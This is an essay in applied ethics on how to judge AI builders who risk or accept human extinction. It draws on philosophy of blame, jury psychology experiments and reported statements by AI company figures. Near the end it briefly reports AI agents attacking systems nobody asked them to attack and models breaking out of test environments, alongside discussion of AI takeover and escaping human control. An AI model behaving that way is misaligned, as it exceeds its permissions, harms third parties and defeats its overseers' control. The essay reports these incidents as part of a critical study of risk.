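Frick argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the appropriate response to that value is to try to sustain humanity. This doesn't require wanting as many happy people as possible, just as someone can want a language to survive without thinking that every extra speaker makes the world better.

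A sceptic can point out that humanity will die out eventually, whatever anyone does. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal point of view it doesn't matter when this happens. An early death matters even though everyone dies in the end, because the person loses years of life, but it isn't clear that anyone loses anything when a species ends early and peacefully. Lenman does think the timing matters to particular generations, who want successors to remember them and carry on their work.

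### What the living care about

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) develops this thought about successors by imagining that you will live a normal lifespan but know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He thinks most people would be dismayed rather than indifferent, even though they wouldn't live to see it, and few would add up the joy and suffering that would end before deciding whether to be sorry. He also thinks some would lose interest in what they were doing. A scientist looking for a cure for cancer, for instance, would have less reason to go on, because the cure might never come or would benefit people only briefly.

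Scheffler infers that people value things other than their own experiences and good consequences. In his view, valuing something is closely connected with wanting it to last, so someone who values humanity will want it to continue even if something else might be more valuable.

The asteroid would also kill everybody's children and friends, as Scheffler acknowledges, so it is hard to tell how much of the dismay is about the species. In Trisel's gentler case of people ceasing to have children, nobody dies early. He doubts that life would become pointless, since most goals, such as graduating, marrying or writing a book, don't require future generations. He also quotes the economist Lester Thurow, who concluded that he didn't care whether humanity lasted another thousand years. Scheffler doesn't claim that everyone shares the attitudes he describes.

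Greaves raises a different doubt in reply to Scheffler's later book, which offers several reasons to care about humanity's survival. These include that we love humanity and that we value things, such as beautiful singing and close friendship, that would disappear with it. She replies that these reasons mostly show that we do care, and that someone who doesn't love humanity can still ask why he should.

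That is a good objection to using Scheffler's argument to prove that Thurow was at fault. It does less to excuse a builder, whose choices affect people who do care. If millions of living people want grandchildren, or want their work to mean something to later generations, a builder who would let the species end without considering those wishes disregards these people, even if he is right that the species has no value of its own. An economist who merely says he doesn't mind has not frustrated anybody's hopes.

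### Handing over control

People often give up control without anything going wrong, as when passengers leave the flying to a pilot or patients let a surgeon decide what to do during an operation. These arrangements are acceptable largely because people agreed to them and can usually refuse next time. So people are not at fault for being indifferent to whether a human or a machine runs the electricity grid, provided it runs well, but they are at fault if they don't care whether the people who depend on it had any say.

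*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) mentions Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion to worship a godhead based on AI. If its followers had let an AI run their own lives, they would have given up only their own control, whereas a builder whose system takes control of everyone gives up other people's control too. It isn't realistic to require unanimous agreement to that, and a majority vote might be enough if people could reverse the handover. But it is much less clear that a vote could permanently bind the minority and everyone born later.

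People could consent to something terrible, so whether an AI takeover would be bad also depends on what the AI systems would do and whether they would have lives of any value themselves.

### Worthy successors

Some people hope that AI systems will carry on what matters about humanity. In *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel describes a talk by Daniel Faggella, who compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could spread the flame much further and have experiences of bliss that humans can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it?

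Shiller's argument is more careful. He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including the capacity to be conscious and to fall in love. He also assumes that leaving out human defects such as ageing and cruelty will be fairly easy. He argues that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if this changes who those future beings are.

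His case for that principle starts with climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to wreck the climate for a small economic gain, even if the people who suffered would never have been born had we chosen otherwise. Shiller sees no good reason to condemn making the future much worse while denying that we should make it much better. Since land, energy and materials are limited, he concludes that we should eventually use them for artificial beings with better lives than ours, and let humanity gradually die out over several generations. The last humans needn't be lonely, because they would have their artificial descendants. He leaves open whether this would be a duty or just the decent thing to do, and he grants that people may have a right to go on having children.

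Shiller's argument depends heavily on the assumption that the machines would be conscious. If they only behaved as though they were happy, nobody would have the better lives, and humanity would have given up its place for nothing. He says he can't properly defend the assumption in the paper.

His argument also depends on rejecting neutrality in at least one form. If Narveson is right that the happiness of someone who doesn't yet exist is no reason to create them, this applies to machines as much as to babies. A builder who gives no weight to the human generations who will never be born can't then count the machines' happiness as a reason to create them. Shiller could reply that one of two populations will exist either way, and that it is better to choose the happier one. But this gives no reason to replace humanity if the alternative is having no successors.

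Scheffler's conservatism suggests another objection. Someone who loves an old friend doesn't want to exchange him for a wittier and kinder stranger, and people who value humanity may reasonably feel the same about a better species. Shiller calls this attachment understandable but finds no weighty justification for it. *Eigenism* offers one answer, based on how new minds are related to the people and relationships already here. On that view, AIs come to matter to us by joining human society, and a large number of strangers wouldn't make up for the loss of that society.

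### Telling an argument from a shrug

Two founders might both tell an interviewer that they don't mind whether humans or machines inherit the Earth, though one has worked through arguments like Shiller's and the other has never given the question any weight. There are ways to tell the two apart even when they give the same answer.

One test is whether they care what the successors would be like. If conscious well-being is what counts, leaving the world to machines that felt nothing or were in constant pain would be a disaster. The founder with the argument should therefore want to know whether his systems are conscious, pay for research on it, and hold back a release if the answer looked bad. A founder who would be just as content with successors that weren't conscious isn't relying on an argument about their welfare.

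It also matters whether they care if anyone agreed. Shiller's restrictions show that he thinks living people have interests that a better future doesn't simply override. Someone who adopts his conclusion without those restrictions is taking only the convenient part of his view.

An argument that nobody is wronged by never being born does not support killing people who already exist. A founder who accepts it should still take every reasonable precaution against killing them, and should care whether extinction would be gentle or violent. If he cites Narveson to excuse skipping a safety test, he is applying an argument about possible people to a danger that existing people face.

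A view's convenience is also a reason to suspect it. Jan Kulveit suggests in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that the risks of AI are painful to think about, especially alongside its progress, and that ideologies can spread by presenting humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This doesn't show that any such belief is false or insincere, but it is a reason to ask whether the founder still acts on his view when doing so loses him money, for instance by delaying a profitable system because it might suffer.

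Someone who is indifferent to humanity's survival and has no argument for that indifference is not always at fault. A postman who has never thought about the far future may still be considerate, and he has little power over it anyway. A builder whose work could affect humanity's survival is at fault if he gives the question no weight, even if neutrality turns out to be correct, because it was only luck that what he ignored didn't matter.

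### Sincere mistakes about what matters

The founder with the argument may still be wrong. Mistakes of fact often excuse people. A nurse who gives the wrong drug because someone else mislabelled the bottle isn't to blame. Philosophers disagree about whether a mistake about right and wrong can excuse someone in the same way.

Michael Zimmerman, in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997), and Gideon Rosen, in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), think moral ignorance often excuses. On their view, a person who does wrong while sincerely believing it permissible is to blame only if he is to blame for the belief. People can't choose their beliefs directly, so he is to blame for the belief only if it came from something he did wrong earlier, such as refusing to listen to criticism. If he sincerely thought then that he had listened enough, he is to blame for refusing only if he was to blame for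 thinking so. He is therefore blameworthy only if his ignorance can be traced back to an occasion when he knew he was doing wrong.

Rosen's example is an ancient Hittite lord who owns slaves. The lord does terrible things, but Rosen thinks it may be unfair to blame him for failing to see that slavery is wrong, because hardly anyone in his society questions it.

Suppose a builder sincerely thinks that preferring humans to machines is a prejudice, like racism. He isn't as isolated as the Hittite lord. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that many people think human extinction would be a catastrophe, though they agree less about why, so the builder has had plenty of prompting to check his view. If he once realised that he ought to examine it and didn't bother, Rosen and Zimmerman can blame him for what follows. They can also blame him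 if he suspects he is wrong and knows that he shouldn't go ahead while in doubt. But if he has listened to the objections and honestly believes he has answered them, he may have a full excuse. The same would then apply to someone who sincerely thinks it right to try to kill everyone, and it is hard to accept that people become less blameworthy for trying this as they become more convinced that it is right.

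Elizabeth Harman, in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011), denies that such beliefs excuse. She thinks that people who act on false moral views typically care too little about what matters, and are to blame for that. Nomy Arpaly defends a related view in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), using the example of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes this is wrong. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because he is responding to Jim as a fellow human being. By the same reasoning, a person who doesn't respond to other people's humanity can deserve blame even if he believes he is acting rightly.

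This seems the better account of a builder who is willing to kill. If preferring humans is a prejudice, then humans and machines deserve equal weight, which is no reason to give humans less. It is wrong to kill a person to make room for a happier baby, and it would still be wrong if the baby were a machine. So the builder must also believe that it is acceptable to kill people so that better-off beings can take their place. Even if he believes this sincerely, he treats people's lives as replaceable when he acts on it.

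For a gentle extinction, the same account gives less definite results, because it makes blame depend on what actually matters. If Frick is right about humanity's value, a builder who is neutral about the species fails to respond to something important. Yet Finneron-Burns and Frick disagree, so at least one of them is wrong about something, and neither seems blameworthy for a mistake about such a difficult question. Someone can make such a mistake by following a plausible argument too far, without any lack of care. Finneron-Burns's argument, after all, starts from what living people could reasonably object to.

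A person can give machines full moral weight and still object to anyone, human or machine, ruling her without her agreement. So the builder can't assume that everyone who objects to AI control is a bigot whose consent he doesn't need, like a prejudiced neighbour who has no right to stop a family from moving in.

The indifferent builder can't use even the most generous version of this excuse. He spends nothing on safety because he doesn't care what happens, not because he was convinced by a theory about prejudice. If he adopted such a theory afterwards, however sincerely, it wouldn't explain what he had already done.

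## How people judge indifference in experiments

Much of the dispute over intent and indifference depends on examples, such as the two arsonists, in which one person seems worse than another. Philosophers and lawyers mostly rely on their own reactions to these examples, and many of them have a theory to defend. Psychologists have presented similar stories to thousands of people who have no such theory.

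### The chairman who didn't care

The best-known story is about an indifferent businessman. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. In the second version, the programme will help the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about that either.

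Of the people who read the first version, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read the second, 77% said he had *not* helped it intentionally. Knobe got similar results from 42 people with a story about a lieutenant who orders a squad up a hill, knowing that some of the soldiers will die, and says he doesn't care at all what happens to them. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the chairman experiment with almost 8,000 people around the world and found the same asymmetry.

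Across Knobe's two experiments, people gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise. Strawson's account would predict this, since not caring about a harm shows a lack of regard for its victims, while not caring about a benefit gives nobody a reason for gratitude. More surprisingly, many people called the harm intentional even though the chairman wasn't aiming at it. Knobe suggests that people's greater readiness to blame than to praise may explain this. Judgments of blame and intention had a correlation of 0.53, but that doesn't show which influenced the other.

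The chairman is only a rough stand-in for the indifferent builder. He knows that the harm will happen, so in legal terms he acts knowingly, whereas the builder believes the chance of harm is one in ten. The score of 4.8 shows that people blame indifference heavily, but Knobe didn't include a chairman who *wanted* to harm the environment, so we can't tell whether they blame it as much as intent.

Mueller, Solan and Darley (2012), in *When Does Knowledge Become Intent*, came closer to the builder's gamble with a story about an employer whose workman is electrocuted during an emergency repair. *The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2014) reports that the study varied how likely the employer thought an injury was, and that 35% of people said he had acted intentionally even when he put the chance at 3%. So a substantial minority will say that someone acted intentionally even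 when he took a smaller risk than the builder did.

### If the chairman had been sorry

Later experiments described people who expressed regret about the harm they would cause. In *Can Unintended Side Effects Be Intentional?*, Guglielmo and Malle (2010) had the chairman call the harm unfortunate before going ahead for profit. People were then much less likely to say that he had harmed the environment intentionally. In *The Folk Strike Back*, Phelan and Sarkissian (2008) described a city planner who starts a programme to clean up toxic waste although he says he feels terrible that it will increase joblessness. Most people denied that he increased joblessness intentionally. The planner also has a nobler goal than profit, so his case can't show on its own that regret made the difference. The chairman's case is better evidence because his goal is still profit.

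Attitude can't be the whole explanation, though, because the chairman is just as indifferent when the programme helps the environment, and few people call that help intentional. People may expect a decent person to resist causing harm, and so see going ahead without reluctance as accepting it. German courts similarly treat indifference to a recognised danger as a form of acceptance.

Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, offered an explanation that doesn't involve morality. A man orders the largest smoothie in the shop. In one version, the cashier tells him that it comes in a commemorative cup, and in another that the price has gone up by a dollar. Either way, he says he doesn't care. Only 45% of people said he got the cup intentionally, but 95% said he intentionally paid the extra dollar. Machery concluded that people think we take on costs intentionally to get a benefit,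 and that they see the environmental damage as a cost. But the regretful executive treats the damage as a cost more clearly than the indifferent one does, so if Machery is right, people should call the damage more intentional when the executive regrets it.

Researchers also disagree about what people mean by "intentionally". Adams and Steadman, two of Knobe's critics, suspected that people use the word because "he didn't do it intentionally" would sound like an excuse. In his reply, Knobe notes that they accept his finding about how people talk and disagree only about what it reveals. When Guglielmo and Malle let people choose among several descriptions of what the executive did, few picked "intentionally" for the side effect, and most preferred "knowingly". The review *The Knobe Effect* divides the rival explanations into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action and those that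 don't, and finds problems with both.

The dispute over the word "intentional" matters less for judging the builders than it may seem. Someone can deny that the regretful executive harmed the environment intentionally and still blame him severely for choosing profit. People who call the indifferent chairman's harm intentional don't have to believe he was trying to cause it.

### Sorting guilty minds

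Lawyers have more reason to care how people use these words, because jurors have to apply them. In *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Shen, Hoffman and colleagues tested whether ordinary Americans grade fault as the Model Penal Code does. They wrote 30 stories in which a man named John causes harm, from coffee spilled on junk mail to a death. Each story had five versions, one for each of the Code's four grades of fault and one in which John is blameless. In one reckless version, John drops some planks on a bike trail. He is aware of a substantial risk that bikers will hit them, but he leaves them there because he wants to get on with his carpentry, and two bikers crash.

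Altogether 1,326 people took part, and nobody in the main experiments saw more than one version of the same story. Some rated how much punishment John deserved, from 0 to 9, while others chose the legal definition that best matched his state of mind.

People punished purposeful harm most, followed by knowing and reckless harm in no consistent order, and then negligent harm, which they punished only slightly more than blameless harm. Without legal definitions, their punishments for knowing and reckless harm differed significantly in only six of the 30 stories, and in one of those they punished recklessness more. Giving them the definitions didn't help them distinguish the two.

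People might have punished knowing and reckless harm similarly because they couldn't tell the two apart, or because they saw the difference and thought it unimportant. The sorting results suggested that people had trouble telling them apart, but even those who sorted at least 75% of the stories correctly didn't punish knowing harm significantly more.

Ginther and colleagues ran new experiments with 1,613 people to test whether the wording was at fault. They removed the original definition's statement that a reckless person "consciously disregards" a risk, because that phrase may sound worse than merely knowing something. The table compares how often people identified each state of mind correctly. Random guesses would be right about 20% of the time.

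| John's state of mind | Correct in 2011 | Correct with new definitions | Average punishment with new definitions (0 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | 78% | 81% | 5.7 |
| Knowing | 50% | 53% | 4.9 |
| Reckless | 40% | 47% | 4.8 |
| Negligent | 48% | 63% | 3.4 |
| Blameless | 88% | 78% | 1.4 |

When the researchers also rewrote the reckless stories, for example by changing "very likely" to "some risk", people recognised recklessness 59% of the time but still punished it about as much as knowledge. Ginther and colleagues take this to support the view that people can see the distinction but don't find it morally important. That seems plausible, but about four in ten answers were still wrong, so confusion could explain part of the result.

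Among the five original phrases for recklessness, one had John "conscious of the likelihood" of harm but said that he "simply doesn't care". The other four said that he ignored the risk or went ahead anyway. The choice of phrase made no significant difference to how much people punished John. This leaves open whether indifference affects blame, because none of the other reckless Johns showed any concern either. They took risks for poor reasons, so readers may well have assumed that they didn't care. A proper test would need a John who takes the same risk while worrying about it and paying to reduce it, as the worried risk-taker does. Ginther and colleagues also didn't test extreme recklessness, the category closest to the indifferent builder.

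### When people do see a difference

In other experiments, people drew clearer distinctions. Robinson and Darley (1995), in *Justice, Liability, and Blame*, found that people assigned more liability for knowing wrongs than for reckless ones. Participants read every version of a story together, which made it obvious that only the state of mind had changed. Mott's *Punishing Risk* reports ten studies in which people's judgments of culpability and punishment did vary with the level of risk.

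People also seem to do better when asked whether someone knew a fact, such as what was in a suitcase, than when asked whether someone knew what would happen. In *Modeling guilty minds*, 212 people read stories about smuggling and judged from a character's behaviour whether he was blameless, negligent, reckless or knowing. They treated knowledge as different in kind from recklessness, not just as awareness of a higher risk. Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoding Guilty Minds*, likewise found that people could apply the Code's grades to questions of fact largely as its drafters assumed. But people tended to think recklessness was enough for punishment in cases where the law usually requires knowledge.

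Knowledge and recklessness may also be more distinct in the person who has them than they seem to an onlooker. In *Predicting the Knowledge–Recklessness Distinction in the Human Brain*, Jones, Vilares and colleagues used brain scans to predict with high accuracy which of the two states a participant was in. This is evidence that the states differ psychologically, but a brain scan can't show that one deserves more blame.

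Another explanation for the muddle is that people interpret the words differently depending on which options they are given. Mott and Solomon (2026), in *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, asked 202 people to imagine themselves as jurors in the trial of a man who steals a car, flees from the police at about 90 miles an hour and kills a driver while going the wrong way down a highway. When people could answer only "knowingly" or "not knowingly", 73% said that he caused the death knowingly. When "recklessly" was also an option, 17% chose "knowingly" and 80% "recklessly".

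Mott and Solomon then ran a version with 198 new participants in which people could call the killing both "knowing" and "reckless". Mentioning recklessness in the judge's instructions and the questions still made a difference: 34% called the killing knowing when it was mentioned, compared with 58% when it wasn't. If jurors voted independently, the chance that all six members of a small jury would call the killing knowing would fall from 4% to 0.1%. Real jurors talk to each other, so these chances are only a rough guide, but a builder on trial for a disaster would have good reason to want the judge to mention recklessness.

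None of these experiments tests the categories of German law, which come closest to capturing whether a person accepted the harm. A project described on the Max Planck Institute's *subjective imputation for deliberately risky behavior* page aims to test them using stories based on real cases of conditional intent and conscious negligence.

### More victims, less blame

Shen's participants punished John more as the harm became more serious, and at every level of harm they punished purposeful harm more than negligent harm. Those stories mainly varied how badly someone got hurt, and people can react differently to the *number* of victims.

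In *The Scope-Severity Paradox* (2011), Nordgren and McDonnell gave people a story about a financial adviser who cheated his clients. People told that he had cheated three clients judged the crime more severe and recommended a longer sentence than people told that he had cheated thirty. The researchers found a similar pattern in real jury awards against companies that had exposed people to toxic substances. They think this happens because a few victims are easier to picture as individuals. That explanation is now less secure, because Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated a classic experiment on charitable giving with about a thousand people and found no preference for identifiable victims.

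Whatever the cause, this looks like a mistake. Hardly anyone shown both advisers together would say that cheating ten times as many people made the second one better. The mistake also gives us reason to distrust our reactions to the builders, because eight billion victims are harder to picture than thirty. If a builder who risks everyone's life seems no worse than a drunk driver, that may be because we fail to imagine the victims, and not because blame levels off in a way that a theory of desert could defend.

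In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied how 2,507 people in Britain and the United States judged human extinction. They adapted a thought experiment of Parfit's that compares peace, a catastrophe that kills most people and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Parfit thought that going from the second to the third was by far the greater loss, because it would also end all future generations. In the researchers' basic version, the lesser catastrophe killed 80% of people, and only about 23% of participants thought that going from there to extinction was a greater loss than going from peace to the lesser catastrophe. Most participants thought that humanity should prevent extinction, but they didn't see it as uniquely bad.

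The answers varied a good deal with the scenario. When the catastrophe left people unable to have children but killed nobody, about 47% of participants thought extinction uniquely bad. The figure was about 77% when participants were told to assume that survivors would go on to build a utopia. The researchers conclude that people normally focus on the immediate deaths and suffering and overlook the long-term future.

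So people's intuitions start close to Finneron-Burns's view that extinction is wrong because of what it does to living people, and move towards Greaves's view once they think about the future. However, the participants judged how bad an outcome would be, not how much to blame someone who risked it. A person could think extinction is only slightly worse than a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and still regard indifference to either as monstrous.

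### Judging builders before a disaster

In most of these stories, the reader already knows that the harm has happened. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, review evidence that outcomes affect judgments of blame and punishment much more than judgments of how *wrong* an act was, which depend mainly on what the person wanted and believed. A bad outcome may also make people think worse of what the person intended or believed.

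People would therefore probably blame the builders less today than after a catastrophe, even though the builders' choices would be the same. Survivors might well also decide that the worried risk-taker had never really been worried.

How much people blame AI developers may also depend on how they see the AI. In three studies reported in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), people who saw more of a human-like mind in an AI system blamed it more for wrongdoing. Joo warns that companies could use their systems as scapegoats. But people can blame the system more without blaming its builder less, just as they can blame a hired killer without excusing whoever hired him. The studies concern who is responsible for a particular harm and don't compare a developer who tried to prevent the harm with one who didn't care.

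An experiment on the four builders could make that comparison fairly easily. People in one group would each read about one builder, with the same one-in-ten risk and the same outcome, and rate how much blame he deserved. A second group would read about all four and rate them together. Separate ratings would show how people react to a builder they come across in the news, while joint ratings would show what they think once they can see the differences. Robinson and Darley's experience suggests that the two sets of ratings might differ. Neither would automatically be the better guide, since comparing the builders can correct an oversight but can also exaggerate whatever feature the experimenter varied.

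### Whether intuitions can settle a ranking

Experiments like these can show how people use words such as "intentionally", and they give lawmakers reason to worry if jurors can't apply a distinction that may decide whether a killing is murder or manslaughter. But they are imperfect even at predicting what juries will do. Shen and colleagues point out that they told participants what was in John's mind, whereas real jurors have to work it out from conflicting evidence.

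These experiments can't show by themselves who deserves more blame. If most people punish knowing and reckless harm alike, the law's distinction between the two may be pointless, or most people may be overlooking a difference that matters. Shen and colleagues write that "the descriptive is never by itself prescriptive". The crooked adviser illustrates this, because nobody would shorten his sentence for cheating more people.

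The findings still matter to the moral argument, because philosophers often appeal to what seems obvious. Finkelstein's argument depends on readers judging the arsonist who won't wait an hour to be worse than the one who kills for life insurance. If most people disagreed even after comparing the two carefully, her argument would be weaker. If they agreed only when the story mentioned the hour first, there would be less reason to trust their reaction. But even if nine people in ten blamed the reluctant intender more than the indifferent builder, anyone defending that judgment would still have to explain why aiming at deaths one regrets is worse than refusing to wait a month to prevent deaths.

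## What AI builders have said and done

Like jurors, people judging real AI builders have to infer attitudes from outward evidence, in this case interviews, essays, company policies and decisions. Much of that evidence comes from people with a company to defend or a grievance against one. Outsiders can learn a good deal from it about what builders believe and something about what they have given up, but very little about which of them don't care whether humanity survives.

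### People who would accept replacement

In October 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* published an essay by David A. Price about "cheerful apocalyptics", his name for people in AI who aren't troubled by the idea of machines pushing humanity aside. The most eminent is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who has won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. According to an extract in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Price asked whether Sutton would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". If people were holding the universe back from being as good as it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK".

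Sutton's answer is first-hand evidence of his view, and it is conditional. He would accept humanity's end if it made the universe better. Although this can sound indifferent, he must care how the universe turns out, so he has more in common with a founder who has an argument for replacing humanity than with one who has never thought about it. His answer doesn't settle whether he would accept the killing of living people who objected, or what he would do to prevent an extinction that made the universe worse. There is also less conduct to judge him by because, as Landymore points out in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, he doesn't make the decisions at a big technology company.

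The evidence about Larry Page, who co-founded Google, is hearsay. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled in his book *Life 3.0* that Page argued passionately that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong. Price repeated the story, and Slashdot and Landymore took it from Price. Landymore places the conversation at a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015, while Slashdot dates it to 2017, the year Tegmark's book came out. Even if Tegmark remembered every word correctly, people at parties sometimes defend views they don't firmly hold, and Page may have been imagining a gradual succession in which nobody is killed.

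Price also asked Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, how common these views are. Lanier, who works at Microsoft but doesn't speak for it, said AI researchers often complain over dinner that people unfairly favour their own species and ought to get out of the way. He thinks few of them really believe this, but that those who do are "positioned in stations of great influence". This is one man's impression of private conversations, so it is more useful as a warning than as an estimate of how many researchers hold the view. The people he describes also differ from the indifferent builder, because they think replacement would be *right*. Any who built systems to bring it about would be intenders, while those who only talk about it hold an alarming opinion.

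### Seeing the danger and carrying on

Far more builders say that they fear a disaster. Jacob Coxon researched how to train AI models at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic. In September 2026 he resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). He said people at Anthropic understand the stakes but race ahead anyway because they believe no rival would be as responsible.

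His description of OpenAI comes closest to first-hand testimony about practical indifference, although people can also fail to take in the stakes because they lack imagination. His description of Anthropic better fits the worried risk-taker. Under the Model Penal Code, the Anthropic staff's better understanding of the danger could even count against them.

Coxon was generalising about a lot of people, and he had spent only four months at Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. He also said that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing for the company, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate given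 the pressure on it, but, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses, he never claimed it was fake.

Two colleagues who were staying on backed him up. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals and values people intend). "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, in a reply that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduced. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Speaking for himself and not the company, he said companies keep building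 AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Hubinger's figure matches the one-in-ten chance that the four hypothetical builders believe in, but he isn't in their position. He is giving a personal estimate of the danger from everyone's AI over ten years, whereas they believe one system they are making has that chance of killing everyone. And his job is to reduce the danger. It is fair to ask whether someone like him makes a disaster less likely or mostly makes it easier for his employer to continue, but that question is about the consequences of his work and gives no reason to think he doesn't care.

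Other leaders in the field have given estimates in the same range. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists 10% to 20% from Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and as much as 20% from Musk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which may cover outcomes short of extinction. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind would say only that the chance is "not zero" when interviewed for *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026). She added that anything more precise would be guessing, and that one of the two things that keep her up at night is whether the company is doing everything it can to mitigate the risks.

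Axios reports that inside an AI company, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. That makes the numbers a poor basis for fine calculations, but the uncertainty does little to excuse going ahead. An engineer who says a bridge has a one-in-ten chance of collapsing shouldn't open it to traffic, even if he means only that he has no idea whether it will hold.

### How common plain indifference is

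No survey appears to measure how many AI builders are indifferent to humanity's survival. The closest research measures what they expect to happen. AI Impacts, a research group, polled machine-learning researchers in 2022, and the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Nolan cites the survey as evidence that the worry isn't new. But two people who both answer 5% could differ greatly in how much they would give up to reduce the risk, so these estimates don't measure indifference.

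In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, even though slowing it might cost their employers money. The number of signatures can't serve as an estimate of how many employees care about humanity's survival, because signing took little effort and some who didn't sign may have disagreed with the proposal.

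Public statements are also a biased sample. People who worry about extinction write essays and resignation letters about it, and people who welcome it argue their case to journalists. Someone who has never given it any weight has no reason to do either, so indifference could be widespread but rarely show in what builders say. A better survey would ask how many months of delay or how large a pay cut researchers would accept to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. They might still promise more than they would give up.

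### Promises to pause

Critics have examined Anthropic's conduct closely, partly because it has done more than most companies to present itself as careful. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safety measures it intends to apply as its models become more capable. In February 2026 it dropped the policy's unilateral commitments to pause, which had applied regardless of what its rivals did. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at the company, resigned that month. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes him as writing of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most".

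On 18 November, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories note that Anthropic warns that AI able to improve itself could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". According to Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026), the Center cited the dropped pause commitments in its announcement and accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

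The signatories include several philosophers who have written about blame and killing, among them R. Jay Wallace, Jeff McMahan and Christopher Kutz. They accuse Anthropic of recklessness and of misleading people about its safety. They don't mention indifference, and their phrase "in the name of the greater good" suggests people too sure of their own good intentions, which is a different fault from not caring.

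According to Fudan University's summary, Anthropic argues that a laboratory that paused while its competitors advanced would fall behind without making the world safer. Anthropic has instead proposed that the leading laboratories slow down or pause together, and has announced plans to convene officials, scientists and competitors to discuss how. Its argument is a version of "others would build it anyway", but the proposal for a joint pause makes that excuse more believable.

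Amodei has also argued publicly for developing AI more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that he was convinced because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation and announced that the company had put off training its next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the delay would last at least six weeks and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens it had already moved.

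OpenAI's record is similarly mixed. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in early September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later OpenAI told reporters that it had started training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. The two statements aren't strictly inconsistent, since "for much longer" leaves room to carry on for now. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments that summer, and said they were pausing some evaluations while they added safeguards. Both companies thus responded to the danger, unlike the squatter in *Regina v Miller*, who noticed the fire he had accidentally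 started and moved to the next room.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers gave failing grades to Musk's xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came last. The institute, which Tegmark founded, campaigns on AI risk. Mistral replied, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the ranking penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safety controls. It also said it was risky for a handful of companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone.

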